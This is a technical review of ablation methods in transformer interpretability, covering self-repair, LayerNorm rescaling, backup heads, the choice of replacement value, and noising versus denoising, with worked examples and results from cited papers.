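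When the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the correct name were zeroed, the rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Reduced copy suppression supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. Changes in later components' outputs therefore provided roughly 86 percent of the compensation. Normalization never supplied more than 0.21 logits, and it slightly increased the damage once more than about 140 heads were removed.

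*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports an even smaller share. In tests of four language models on true-or-false statements, rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses checked.

Neither result contradicts Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate of 30 percent, because that estimate is a share of a head's direct effect on ordinary text. The choice of output also matters, since GPT-2 XL's logit difference on this task is only about 4.5 and rescaling adds less to it than to a single logit of 12. Gupta and colleagues' $N$ also covers only the final normalization. If rescaling inside the model changes what a later head computes, their method counts that change under $R$ or $B$.

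Compensation also varies between models. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where the ablated heads had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits in the 410-million-parameter model but only about 0.12 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The small model normally applies 1.1 logits of copy suppression and the large one only 0.2, so the large model has less suppression to release. Its other attention heads also responded less. Results from small models may therefore overstate self-repair in larger ones, though the 70 percent in Chinchilla shows that size is not the only factor.

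### Finding a dormant backup

A component that acts only when others are missing is difficult to find in the unmodified model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a small constructed example. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and let $a_b$ be the backup's activation, which is 1 normally and 0 if the experimenter ablates it. Together they add

$$\left[\,q + (1 - q)\,a_b\,\right] w$$

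to the logits, where $w$ is a fixed vector. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to its activation is zero. The same is true of an irrelevant head that does not appear in the formula at all. Once $q = 0$, the bracket equals $a_b$, and the backup supplies the whole contribution. No score that uses only a head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can tell these two heads apart.

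Conditional co-ablation, the method that the paper proposes, measures each head in both situations:

1. Ablate the head alone and measure how much the logits change.
2. Ablate the primary heads, and use the resulting logits as a new baseline.
3. Ablate the head as well, and measure the change from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size in step 3, and rank the heads by this growth.

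The size is a squared change over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the original token probabilities, so the experimenter does not need to know the right answer. Step 4 subtracts the importance a head already had.

The researchers used the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small as the primary heads, then tested how well several scores picked out the eight documented backups among the other 141 heads. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

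| Score | Model state | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score, a variant of AtP\* | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect without the subtraction | Name Movers removed | 0.758 |
| Correlation with the Name Movers' activity | Intact | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

The correlation score shows that the intact model contains useful evidence, since backups tend to produce large outputs on the same prompts as the Name Movers. The proof does not rule out such a score, because the score compares heads with each other instead of measuring each one separately. Conditional co-ablation is also less precise than its AUC might suggest, since only four of its top eight heads are documented backups.

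The test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the Name Movers. The researchers therefore built a second reference set of five heads using attention patterns, copying behavior and small direct contributions in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation recovered those heads with an AUC of 0.983.

### How the work moves to other heads

The direct contributions of all 144 heads show how the model keeps most of its logit difference after losing the Name Movers.

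| Heads | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| **Logit difference of the whole model** | **2.57** | **2.29** |

The documented backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.16, so the backups provided only about half of the compensation. The other heads include the two Negative Name Movers, whose reduced suppression probably explains much of the 1.16 gain, given McDougall and colleagues' estimate of 39 percent. Both gains also include some rescaling, because each run's contributions use that run's own normalization factor.

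The researchers next removed the Name Movers while holding the eight backups at their original outputs so that the backups couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by another 0.57, only half of what the backups had gained, perhaps because other heads compensated for this intervention too.

### The test with frozen normalization

To check whether rescaling had created the backup signal, the researchers recorded the normalization factor of every LayerNorm in the intact run, then repeated the ablations with the factors frozen at those values. This test is stricter than freezing only the final factor because it also blocks rescaling inside the model.

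Freezing the rescaling separated the backups from the other heads more clearly, raising the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 81% of their growth, which fell on average from 0.076 to 0.062. The average growth of the other heads fell further, from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling had therefore made ordinary heads look more like backups. Also freezing the mean that LayerNorm subtracts gave almost the same AUC, 0.978.

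Rescaling thus obscures the backup signal but does not create it. The score of 0.81 squares the changes in the logits and measures how much a head's ablation effect grows, rather than how much of the lost logit the head restores. It therefore does not mean that later components supply 81 percent of the compensation.

### Results outside GPT-2 small

No other model has a documented list of backups, so the paper used a different test on eight models from six families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model read a random sequence of tokens twice. The researchers removed four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the first time. They then removed ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation and measured how much less probable the repeated tokens became.

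In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the four induction heads and ten random ones. The drop in log-probability was 1.9 times as large in Pythia-160M and 22.5 times as large in Qwen2.5-7B. But the AtP\* variant that had done poorly at finding the Name Movers' backups did slightly better here, with an average ratio of 6.86 compared with 6.70. It used only the intact model. A method can score well on this test by choosing any important heads, dormant or not, so the results are weak evidence that other models have similar backups.

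A more direct test measured how much performance fell when the researchers stopped individual heads from responding to an ablation. Conditional co-ablation's ranking agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 combinations of prompts and removed heads in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method is therefore a much weaker guide to compensation in general than to the eight documented backups.

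### Is self-repair an artifact of ablation?

Ablation can produce internal activations that no text would produce, and the model was not trained to handle them. Rushing and Nanda warn that many cases of self-repair may be uninteresting consequences of this. They had assumed self-repair was intentional until they found that LayerNorm accounts for part of it. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect puzzling because it protects a model from damage that never happens in normal use.

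The backups in GPT-2 small respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular, not to any large disturbance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the Name Movers in depth, in damage to the task, and in how much their removal changed the output. Removing these sets instead of the Name Movers gave an AUC of about 0.40 for identifying the backups, which is worse than guessing.

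Some compensating components are also active in ordinary runs. McDougall and colleagues sampled ordinary web text from the 5 percent of cases where head 10.7 had the largest effect. Of the sampled cases in which the head helped the model, 80 percent fit their description of copy suppression. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers in five of seven model families partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. When the researchers scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's reversal grew or shrank roughly in proportion. This pattern doesn't appear between neighboring layers in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the Name Mover results.

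Ahmad and colleagues varied a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They paired true statements with false ones and found one or two neurons in each model that carried much of the verdict. They then moved these neurons from their value on one statement ($\lambda = 1$) to their value on its partner ($\lambda = -1$), which keeps them within the range that ordinary text produces. The contribution of a later neuron or other direction $r$ closely followed a straight line:

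$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the contribution grows as the signal weakens. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. This proportion may not hold in general, because the researchers selected directions linked to words for truth and falsehood. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the responses at two values between them, typically to within 9 percent of the range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation reveals existing opposition rather than activating a reserve mechanism.

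The Backup Name Movers also respond gradually. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduced the Name Movers' outputs in four equal steps, the average effect of ablating a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. As a group, the backups already support the right answer and support it more when the Name Movers' signal weakens, so the negative slope does not mean that they merely oppose the Name Movers.

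Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may correct whatever error remains in the answer so far, so a later head does a job when an earlier one has not. This would explain compensation without a repair system. They observed Backup Name Movers copying names in ordinary text without any ablation. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, the backups began copying names on the indirect-object task too. But they also noticed that induction heads don't seem to get repaired, so the explanation probably doesn't apply to every kind of head.

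The evidence therefore suggests that much of the response from later components is part of the model's normal computation, which ablation exposes. It does not show that training selected any of these components for repair. LayerNorm's rescaling is the clearest case of compensation as a side effect.

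## Does it matter what replaces the removed output?

Under SUTVA, each replacement value counts as a different version of the treatment, so "the effect of ablating head 9.6" has no definite value until the experimenter specifies the replacement. Specifying it makes the result well defined, but results from different replacements still measure different effects.

There is no neutral default replacement. *Through the Looking Glass* points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Besides zero, mean and resample ablation, researchers can use optimal ablation, which inserts the constant vector that gives the model the lowest loss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) credits this method to a 2024 paper by Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson.

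### The mean and the deviation

The differences are easiest to see by splitting a head's output into two parts:

$$C = m + \delta .$$

Here $m$ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and $\delta$ is its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Each replacement removes a different part of this output. The last column gives the direct change in the logit, with the normalization factor held at its original value $S$.

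| Replacement | New output | Direct change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | $-w \cdot (m + \delta)/S$ |
| Mean | $m$ | $-w \cdot \delta/S$ |
| Resample | $m + \delta'$ | $-w \cdot (\delta - \delta')/S$ |
| Optimal | $c^*$ | $-w \cdot (m + \delta - c^*)/S$ |

Zero ablation measures what the model loses when the head adds nothing. Mean ablation measures what it loses when the head's output no longer depends on the prompt. Resampling substitutes the head's output on another prompt, which may push the model toward a wrong prediction. The head's deviations from its mean output average to zero over the reference set, so the direct change under resampling, averaged over many draws, equals the direct change under mean ablation. The total effects can still differ because later components respond nonlinearly.

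The direct effects of zero and mean ablation differ by $w \cdot m/S$, the contribution of the head's average output. This term cancels on some tasks. For example, if "Mary" is the right name in half of the indirect-object prompts and the wrong one in the other half, a constant output that favors "Mary" helps as often as it hurts, so it adds nothing to the average logit difference. On ordinary text, a constant output can be useful because some tokens are the right answer far more often than others.

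The BOS value in Zheng and colleagues' robot controller is almost constant. It looks important when zeroed and irrelevant when resampled. Both results are correct, because the model depends on the value but not on its variation.

Optimal ablation replaces the output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can give a lower average loss on the data used to choose that constant. For an output at a single position, resampling from unrelated prompts cannot do better either, because it amounts to picking a constant at random each time. If the loss grew with the squared distance between the old output and the new one, the best constant would be the mean. Any difference between the best constant and the mean therefore reflects how the rest of the model responds to the replacement.

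Mean ablation also depends on the text used to compute the mean. A mean over indirect-object prompts keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the fact that two people appear in the sentence, while a mean over general web text does not. Two papers that both report "mean ablation" may therefore have removed different information.

### What each replacement does to the length of the stream

Let $q$ be the rest of the final stream, and suppose for now that it doesn't respond to the ablation, as with a last-layer head in Pythia. The stream's squared length is then

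$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{original:} \quad & |q + m|^2 + 2\,(q + m)\cdot\delta + |\delta|^2 \\
\text{resample:} \quad & |q + m|^2 + 2\,(q + m)\cdot\delta' + |\delta'|^2 \\
\text{mean:} \quad & |q + m|^2 \\
\text{zero:} \quad & |q|^2
\end{aligned}
$$

Let $V$ be the average squared length of a deviation. Resampling leaves a squared length of $|q + m|^2 + V$ on average over draws, which is always $V$ more than mean ablation leaves. If the head's deviations are unrelated to the rest of the stream, the original stream has the same average squared length as the resampled one, so resampling changes the normalization factor on individual prompts but does not shift it systematically.

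Mean ablation reduces the stream's squared length by $V$. Zero ablation reduces it by a further $2\,q \cdot m + |m|^2$, which is positive unless the head's average output points against the rest of the stream.

Experimenters often look only at prompts where a head is especially active. On those prompts, the head's deviation tends to be long and aligned with the rest of the residual stream, so even resampling the head's output usually shortens the stream.

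Suppose the rest of the stream has length 20. The head's average output has length 2 and a cosine of 0.1 with the rest, and its deviation on this prompt has length 3 and a cosine of about 0.16 with everything else. The full stream then has length 21. Let the correct logit be 12, of which the average output supplies 0.1 and the deviation 0.4. The resampled deviation also has length 3, but is unrelated to the stream and to the answer. The LayerNorm identity from earlier then gives these results:

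| Replacement | New length | $S/S'$ | Change with $S$ held fixed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20.0 | 1.050 | −0.50 | +0.08 |
| Mean | 20.3 | 1.035 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Resample | 20.5 | 1.023 | −0.40 | −0.13 |

The head looks harmful under zero ablation, irrelevant under mean ablation and helpful under resampling. If the normalization factor didn't change, the head would look helpful under all three, and the measured effects would differ by at most 0.1.

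### Scale ratios in Pythia and GPT-2

The formulas rank the three ablation methods in the same order that Rushing and Nanda found for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the normalization factor shrank in 90.66 percent of cases under resampling, 98.75 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. In the remaining resampling cases, the resampled output left the residual stream at least as long as the original output had.

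These figures show how often the factor shrank, not by how much. They also describe a favorable case, since Rushing and Nanda chose this head for how well it shows the effect. In a separate test without the filter for direct effect, they found that ablating a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5 percent, which is enough to add about 0.6 to a logit of 12.

When the stream shortens this much, the sign of a result can reverse. For example, zero-ablating the last-layer head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the logit that the head had been supporting. Zeroing makes this more likely if the head's average output lengthens the stream but adds little to the correct token's logit.

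The replacement matters much less for some heads than for others. In GPT-2 small, zeroing head 11.3 changed the normalization factor more than the other two replacements did, but for another head in the same layer all three had similar effects. The formulas suggest that the second head's average output is either short or has little effect on the stream's length. Because of the extreme cases, Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to freeze the normalization factor.

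### Removing a whole set of components

The replacement matters less when researchers remove many important components together and count how often the model's top token changes. *Through the Looking Glass* trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and split it into 46,080 components, each an MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head. For each prediction, the paper found the components that contributed most to the predicted token and replaced their outputs at that position. The top token changed in 81 percent of cases with zeros, 74 percent with means and 75 percent with resampled values. The paper attributes this to the loss of a large contribution, which occurs whichever value replaces it.

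The choice of outcome measure probably helps too. The final normalization divides every logit by the same number, so it cannot change which logit is highest. The spillover that produced the sign reversal in Pythia therefore cannot affect a count of changed predictions, though it can affect the correct token's logit. *Through the Looking Glass* found that removing helpful components from the original GPT-2 appeared to improve the model when it measured raw logits.

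The paper recommends the margin instead, which is the predicted token's logit minus that of its strongest rival. In some models, up to 45 percent of removals appeared helpful by either the raw logit or the margin and harmful by the other. The final normalization multiplies the logits, so a shorter stream makes the margin grow too, although the rescaling can't change its sign. The paper, however, reasons that the shorter stream shifts all logits by the same amount, which would cancel in the margin.

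Li and Subramani compared zero and mean ablation in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks ranging from addition to science questions. For each task they used gradient-based methods to find a circuit, the set of components most responsible for the model's answers. A component belonged to the circuit if it ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of the examples. They then ablated the whole circuit and measured the drop in accuracy. For mean ablation, they averaged each component's output over altered versions of the target task's prompts, separately for each token position.

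Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP layers. For circuits made of single MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on which search method found the circuit. The table shows the average results for one of the two search methods.

| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, heads and MLP layers | 0.56 | 0.59 |
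| Necessity, neurons | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap, heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

Necessity is the accuracy lost from ablating a circuit minus the accuracy lost from ablating a similar random set, as a share of the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy the model loses on a task from ablating that task's circuit than from ablating the circuits of other tasks. The results with both replacements support the study's main conclusion that circuits of heads and MLP layers are important but barely specific to their task, while neuron circuits are much more specific.

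The larger gap for neurons under mean ablation may come from the choice of reference set. When Li and Subramani ablated another task's neurons, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average on the target task. This preserved any constant contribution those neurons make to the target task, which probably made ablating them less harmful.

Comparisons between methods can also hold when the replacement changes. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) proposes a way to split a weight matrix into parts that form small circuits, and tests it against other methods on an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. The main tests used mean ablation. The new method kept its advantage when the tests were repeated with zero ablation, using the same rankings and selected parts.

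This agreement is less reassuring for single heads. Ablating a whole circuit usually causes a large drop in accuracy, which a shift of a few tenths of a logit barely changes, but that shift can be as large as the entire effect of a single head.

### Keeping only a few components

The choice of replacement matters far more in the opposite experiment, where researchers keep a circuit and replace everything else. When *Through the Looking Glass* did this with the components it had identified, the model kept its original prediction in 33 percent of cases when the replacement values were zeros, 5 percent when they were means and 3 percent when they were resampled.

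According to the paper, zeroing everything outside the circuit makes the circuit look better than it is, because it removes the contributions that lower the predicted token's logit. In this model, those contributions add up to about twenty times the net contribution in the token's favor, so removing them can raise the logit above its value in the intact model.

That cannot be the whole reason, because zeroing also deletes support. The paper selects components until their contributions reach 90 percent of the net total. The components outside this set must therefore add up to about 10 percent in the token's favor, since support among them cancels nearly all the opposition. The effect on rival tokens is probably just as important. As the paper notes elsewhere, zeroing the other components also removes their contributions to competing answers. In a sample of 150 predictions, the model gave its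 original answer 12 percent of the time with no components kept at the position, only the token's own embedding.

Normalization may add to the advantage of replacing removed outputs with zeros. When most outputs are zero, each normalization step scales the few remaining contributions up to full length, so the components that were kept receive a strong, clean signal. With means or resampled values, the same contributions are only a small part of the input to those components. *Through the Looking Glass* did not test this explanation separately.

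Small sufficient circuits also appear when the removed outputs are replaced with something more realistic than zeros. The paper reports two searches for the smallest set of components that reproduces each prediction. The first replaced all other components' outputs with zeros. The second replaced them with the output of a linear map fitted to predict what each layer normally adds to the stream. The sets had a median size of 16 components with zeros and 18 with the map's output, after excluding predictions that the map's output produced by itself.

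The search uses the right answer and can pick a different set for each background, so it shows that a small sufficient set exists in both cases, but not that a set chosen beforehand would work in both. The survival rates of 33, 5 and 3 percent measure how often a set chosen beforehand works, and they depend heavily on the replacement.

### When the mean is almost zero

Zero and mean ablation can also give similar results because they insert nearly the same number. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven language models process grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. The pairs cover 67 phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. Each unit was a single entry of the residual stream after a layer, so ablating it removes everything that components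 up to that point have written to that entry.

For each grammatical phenomenon, one study selected the 1 percent of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. It then ablated these units and measured how much less often the model preferred the grammatical sentence in new pairs. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the drops under zero ablation and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2.

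The researchers point out that the models with high correlations have average activations of around 0.0001 or less, while GPT-2's are often clearly different from zero. They seem to have calculated one average over all units in all layers, although they also describe it as a unit's typical value. If they used a single average, "mean ablation" in the five models meant setting every selected unit to about 0.0001. A correlation of 0.99 is then almost guaranteed and doesn't show that results would agree if each unit were set to its own mean.

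The average drops across all seven models reveal a difference that the correlations don't capture:

| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Selected units | 7.61 points | 7.88 points |
| Random units | 1.68 points | 5.82 points |
| Difference | 5.93 points | 2.06 points |

The effect of ablating the selected units barely changed, but ablating random units became more than three times as harmful, so the evidence that the selected units are special shrank by about two thirds. GPT2-XL and Gemma probably account for most of the change, since the two replacements are nearly identical in the other five models. If so, the gap between selected and random units may have shrunk very little in those five. A comparison of replacements needs to include the random-unit control, because the choice of replacement can change the control result more than the selected-unit result.

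### Code that ablates something else

Researchers can usually find the replacement value in a paper's methods section, but a mistake in the code can change the intervention without the experimenter knowing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such a mistake while checking an existing program meant to zero one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small.

Each of the 12 heads in a layer first produces a vector $z_h$ with 64 entries. The model joins these vectors into one with 768 entries, then multiplies it by an output matrix. That product is a sum over heads:

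$$o = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h .$$

Every term in the sum has 768 entries, so each head writes to the whole of $o$. To remove head $h$, the code must set $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty program instead zeroed a block of 64 entries in $o$, as if each head still had its own block after the multiplication. This deleted one twelfth of the entries in every head's contribution and left the other eleven twelfths of the target head's in place.

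Huang compared the two versions on a simple copying task, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured under the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the five most important heads under one version were all different from the top five under the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top heads again didn't overlap.

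The correct version found heads with a real effect on the task. Ablating each of its top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 on new examples, compared with 0.029 for random heads. The faulty version would have led a researcher to study five different heads, and a paper would have described both experiments as "zero ablation of single heads".

Using a mean or a resampled value in the faulty program would not fix the problem, because the block of 64 entries belongs to all the heads. Huang guards against the error with automatic tests, which check that the intervention zeroes exactly the intended part of the output matrix's input, leaves the rest unchanged, and stops affecting the model once the experimenter turns it off. Huang found the error in one program, so the finding doesn't show how common it is in published work.

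### Activations that no text produces

Interventions other than ablation can also put a model in a state it never reaches in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured this for three of them, including one that adds the average difference between two classes of input. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. They did not test ablating attention heads, but their arguments apply to it.

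Resampling combines an output that the head produced on one prompt with the stream from another. Grant and colleagues prove that such mixtures can be unnatural even if both parts are natural. Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates and always lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its center.

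The mean can be unnatural as well. In one of their examples, a small network recognizes class A by a positive score. It sees only two class A vectors, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and calculates the score from a vector $h$ as

$$
\begin{aligned}
s ={}& \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\
&+ \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) \\
&+ \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) .
\end{aligned}
$$

The scores are 0.25 and 0.5, so the network recognizes both vectors. But their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), has a score of zero. Replacing a class A vector with the class average would destroy the information that it belongs to class A, even though both vectors share that information.

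Grant and colleagues use the example to show how an intervention can appear to work for the wrong reason. The two class B vectors, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both score zero. Adding the average difference between the classes raises their scores to 0.5 and 0.25, so the network assigns both to class A. But the first vector's score comes entirely from the third term, which is zero for every natural input. The intervention has activated a hidden pathway that the network never uses, even though the experiment seems to confirm that the added vector represents class A.

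Unnatural activations can also be harmless, for example when the change is along a direction that doesn't affect later layers. A change that only rescales the final stream is harmless too, because normalization undoes it. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmful depends on the claim a researcher is making, since a change that doesn't affect the output may still mislead someone studying an intermediate step. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in varied contexts, because a hidden effect may appear in only some of them.

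Looking natural is not enough reason to prefer a replacement. Zero ablation usually changes the residual stream's length the most, but replacing the output with its mean or a resampled output can also put the model in a state it was never trained to handle.

### The case for zero ablation

Sometimes researchers want to know what happens without a component. For example, an engineer who prunes heads to make a model smaller will run it with those heads contributing nothing. Zero ablation recreates that situation exactly, including the smaller normalization factor and the responses of later components, so these spillovers are part of the effect the engineer wants to measure. Zero ablation also needs no reference set, so two researchers who write correct code will apply the same treatment.

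Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used zeroing in this way to search for heads that models need for particular abilities, such as mathematics or writing code. In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, zeroing as few as five heads lowered performance on the target ability by up to 60 percent and left performance on unrelated tasks largely the same.

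The unrelated tasks are an important control because, if the zeros had disrupted the model in general, it should have done worse at everything. The result does not show that the five heads perform mathematics by themselves, and preliminary tests that kept only the task's heads and zeroed most of the others gave poor results. The result also leaves open whether the task depends on how these heads respond to a problem or on a constant part of their output.

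*Thinking Sparks!* reports removals that are harder to interpret. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed groups of roughly 5 to 10 heads in two models trained to reason step by step. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing the heads they had linked to trivia questions reduced the scores on all four reasoning benchmarks to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing its trivia heads raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 40.0 to 50.0 percent, and zeroing either of two other groups raised it to 53.3 percent. The AIME has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to three or four problems.

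The smaller model's collapse shows that it can't work without those heads, but not that they do any reasoning. They may supply a constant that every later layer relies on. Mean ablation of the same heads would help distinguish these possibilities. If the scores recovered, the model needed the heads' average output rather than their response to each problem.

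## Does a component's measured effect hold when other components change?

Two heads that share a normalization factor can change each other's measured effects without either one responding to the other. Suppose each head writes 2 along the direction that determines the answer, and the rest of the stream has length 3 at right angles to that direction. If the heads write a total of $t$, the stream has length $\sqrt{t^2 + 9}$, and the readout after normalization is, up to a constant,

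$$f(t) = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + 9}} .$$

| Heads present | $t$ | Length of stream | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 5.00 | 0.800 |
| One | 2 | 3.61 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |

Removing one head lowers the readout by only 0.245, because the stream gets shorter and normalization then raises the other head's contribution from 0.400 to 0.555. Removing both heads lowers the readout by 0.800, far more than twice 0.245. Adding one head to a stream that has neither raises the readout by 0.555. The heads are identical, so each one's equal share of the readout is 0.400, which is also its direct effect in the full model. The 0.245 measured by removal understates that share, and the 0.555 measured by addition overstates it.

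Removing both heads together causes a drop 0.309 larger than the sum of the drops from removing each separately. Normalization alone creates this interaction, which nearly disappears when the heads are a small part of the stream. If the part of the stream at right angles to the heads has length 30 instead of 3, removing one head causes a drop of 0.0656 and adding one causes a gain of 0.0665. The final normalization should therefore create little interaction between two ordinary heads in a large model, but it can create much more when an experimenter changes many heads at once.

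### Noising and denoising

Removing a head from a full stream resembles noising, which puts a corrupted value into a clean run. Adding a head to an empty stream resembles denoising, which puts a clean value into a corrupted run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising and denoising estimate quantities that differ by an interaction.

Their argument requires four runs. The first index of $Y$ gives the prompt used for the rest of the model, and the second gives the prompt used to compute the component's output. An index is 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one.

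| Run | Rest of the model | Component's output | Readout with two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y_{11}$ | clean | clean | 0.800 |
| $Y_{10}$ | clean | corrupted | 0.555 |
| $Y_{01}$ | corrupted | clean | 0.555 |
| $Y_{00}$ | corrupted | corrupted | 0 |

The last column treats one of the two heads as the component and the other as the rest, with "corrupted" meaning that a head writes nothing. The effects are

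$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{noising} &= Y_{11} - Y_{10}, \\
\text{denoising} &= Y_{01} - Y_{00}, \\
\text{interaction} &= Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00} .
\end{aligned}
$$

Noising equals denoising plus the interaction. In the example, 0.245 is 0.555 minus 0.309, apart from rounding.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising result the pure indirect effect and the noising result the natural indirect effect. "Indirect" means that the prompt's influence passes through the component. Later layers can respond in all four runs, so interpretability researchers would usually call both results total effects. The "rest" is whatever reaches the later layers without passing through the component, which for a head means the stream from earlier layers and the other heads in its own layer.

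Denoising measures the component's effect while everything around it is corrupted. It does not isolate what the component does by itself, although the word "pure" suggests that it does. If an experimenter swapped the labels "clean" and "corrupted", each effect would take the other's value with the opposite sign. In the example, neither effect equals the head's share of 0.400.

Heimersheim and Nanda explained the gap between noising and denoising with logic gates. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer (an OR gate), noising one has no effect, while denoising one fully restores the answer. If both heads are required (an AND gate), noising one destroys the answer and denoising one restores nothing. On a scale where the answer is worth 1, the interaction is −1 for the OR gate and +1 for the AND gate. Two heads under a shared normalization factor behave like a weak OR gate, even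 though neither duplicates the other's mechanism.

### When the interaction is large

An interaction needs a curved path to the output. If the readout were a straight-line function of the stream, a component would add the same amount in any context. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make this exact. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_R$ the change in the rest, and $\bar H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. Then

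$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar H\, \delta_R .$$

In the two-head example, both changes equal 2 and the average second derivative of $f$ is −0.077, which gives 2 × 2 × (−0.077) = −0.31. The interaction is therefore small if either the component or the rest barely changes between the prompts, or if the later layers are nearly linear over that range. Normalization is one source of curvature, along with attention softmax and the nonlinear functions in MLP layers. The formula includes all of these sources without separating their contributions.

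In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) derives a similar formula for ablations that edit a model's weights. When two layers are ablated, the cross-layer part of their interaction is again an integral of a mixed second derivative. Khemais also bounds RMSNorm's sensitivity to small input changes by the largest learned gain divided by the root mean square of the stream. The response weakens as the stream vector gets longer, as in the example with length 30.

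Khemais objects that *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* does not specify how close to linear a model has to be. Khemais derives a numerical limit on how much one attention layer's output can change when a single key or value changes. The limit held at all twelve places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but Khemais has not yet extended it across several layers. A search for indirect-object circuits in the same model found a measurable interaction in three of five cases.

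Some artificial models have almost no interactions between components. Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use the resulting models to check whether their methods recover a known circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs and found essentially zero interaction throughout 99 of them, because each operation reads only the variables it needs and the program keeps those variables in separate directions. A method can therefore pass this kind of test even if it can't handle interactions.

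### How far the rankings diverge

Researchers often use patching to rank heads, so a practical test is whether noising and denoising rank them the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models with both methods on five tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Task | What differs in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
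|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
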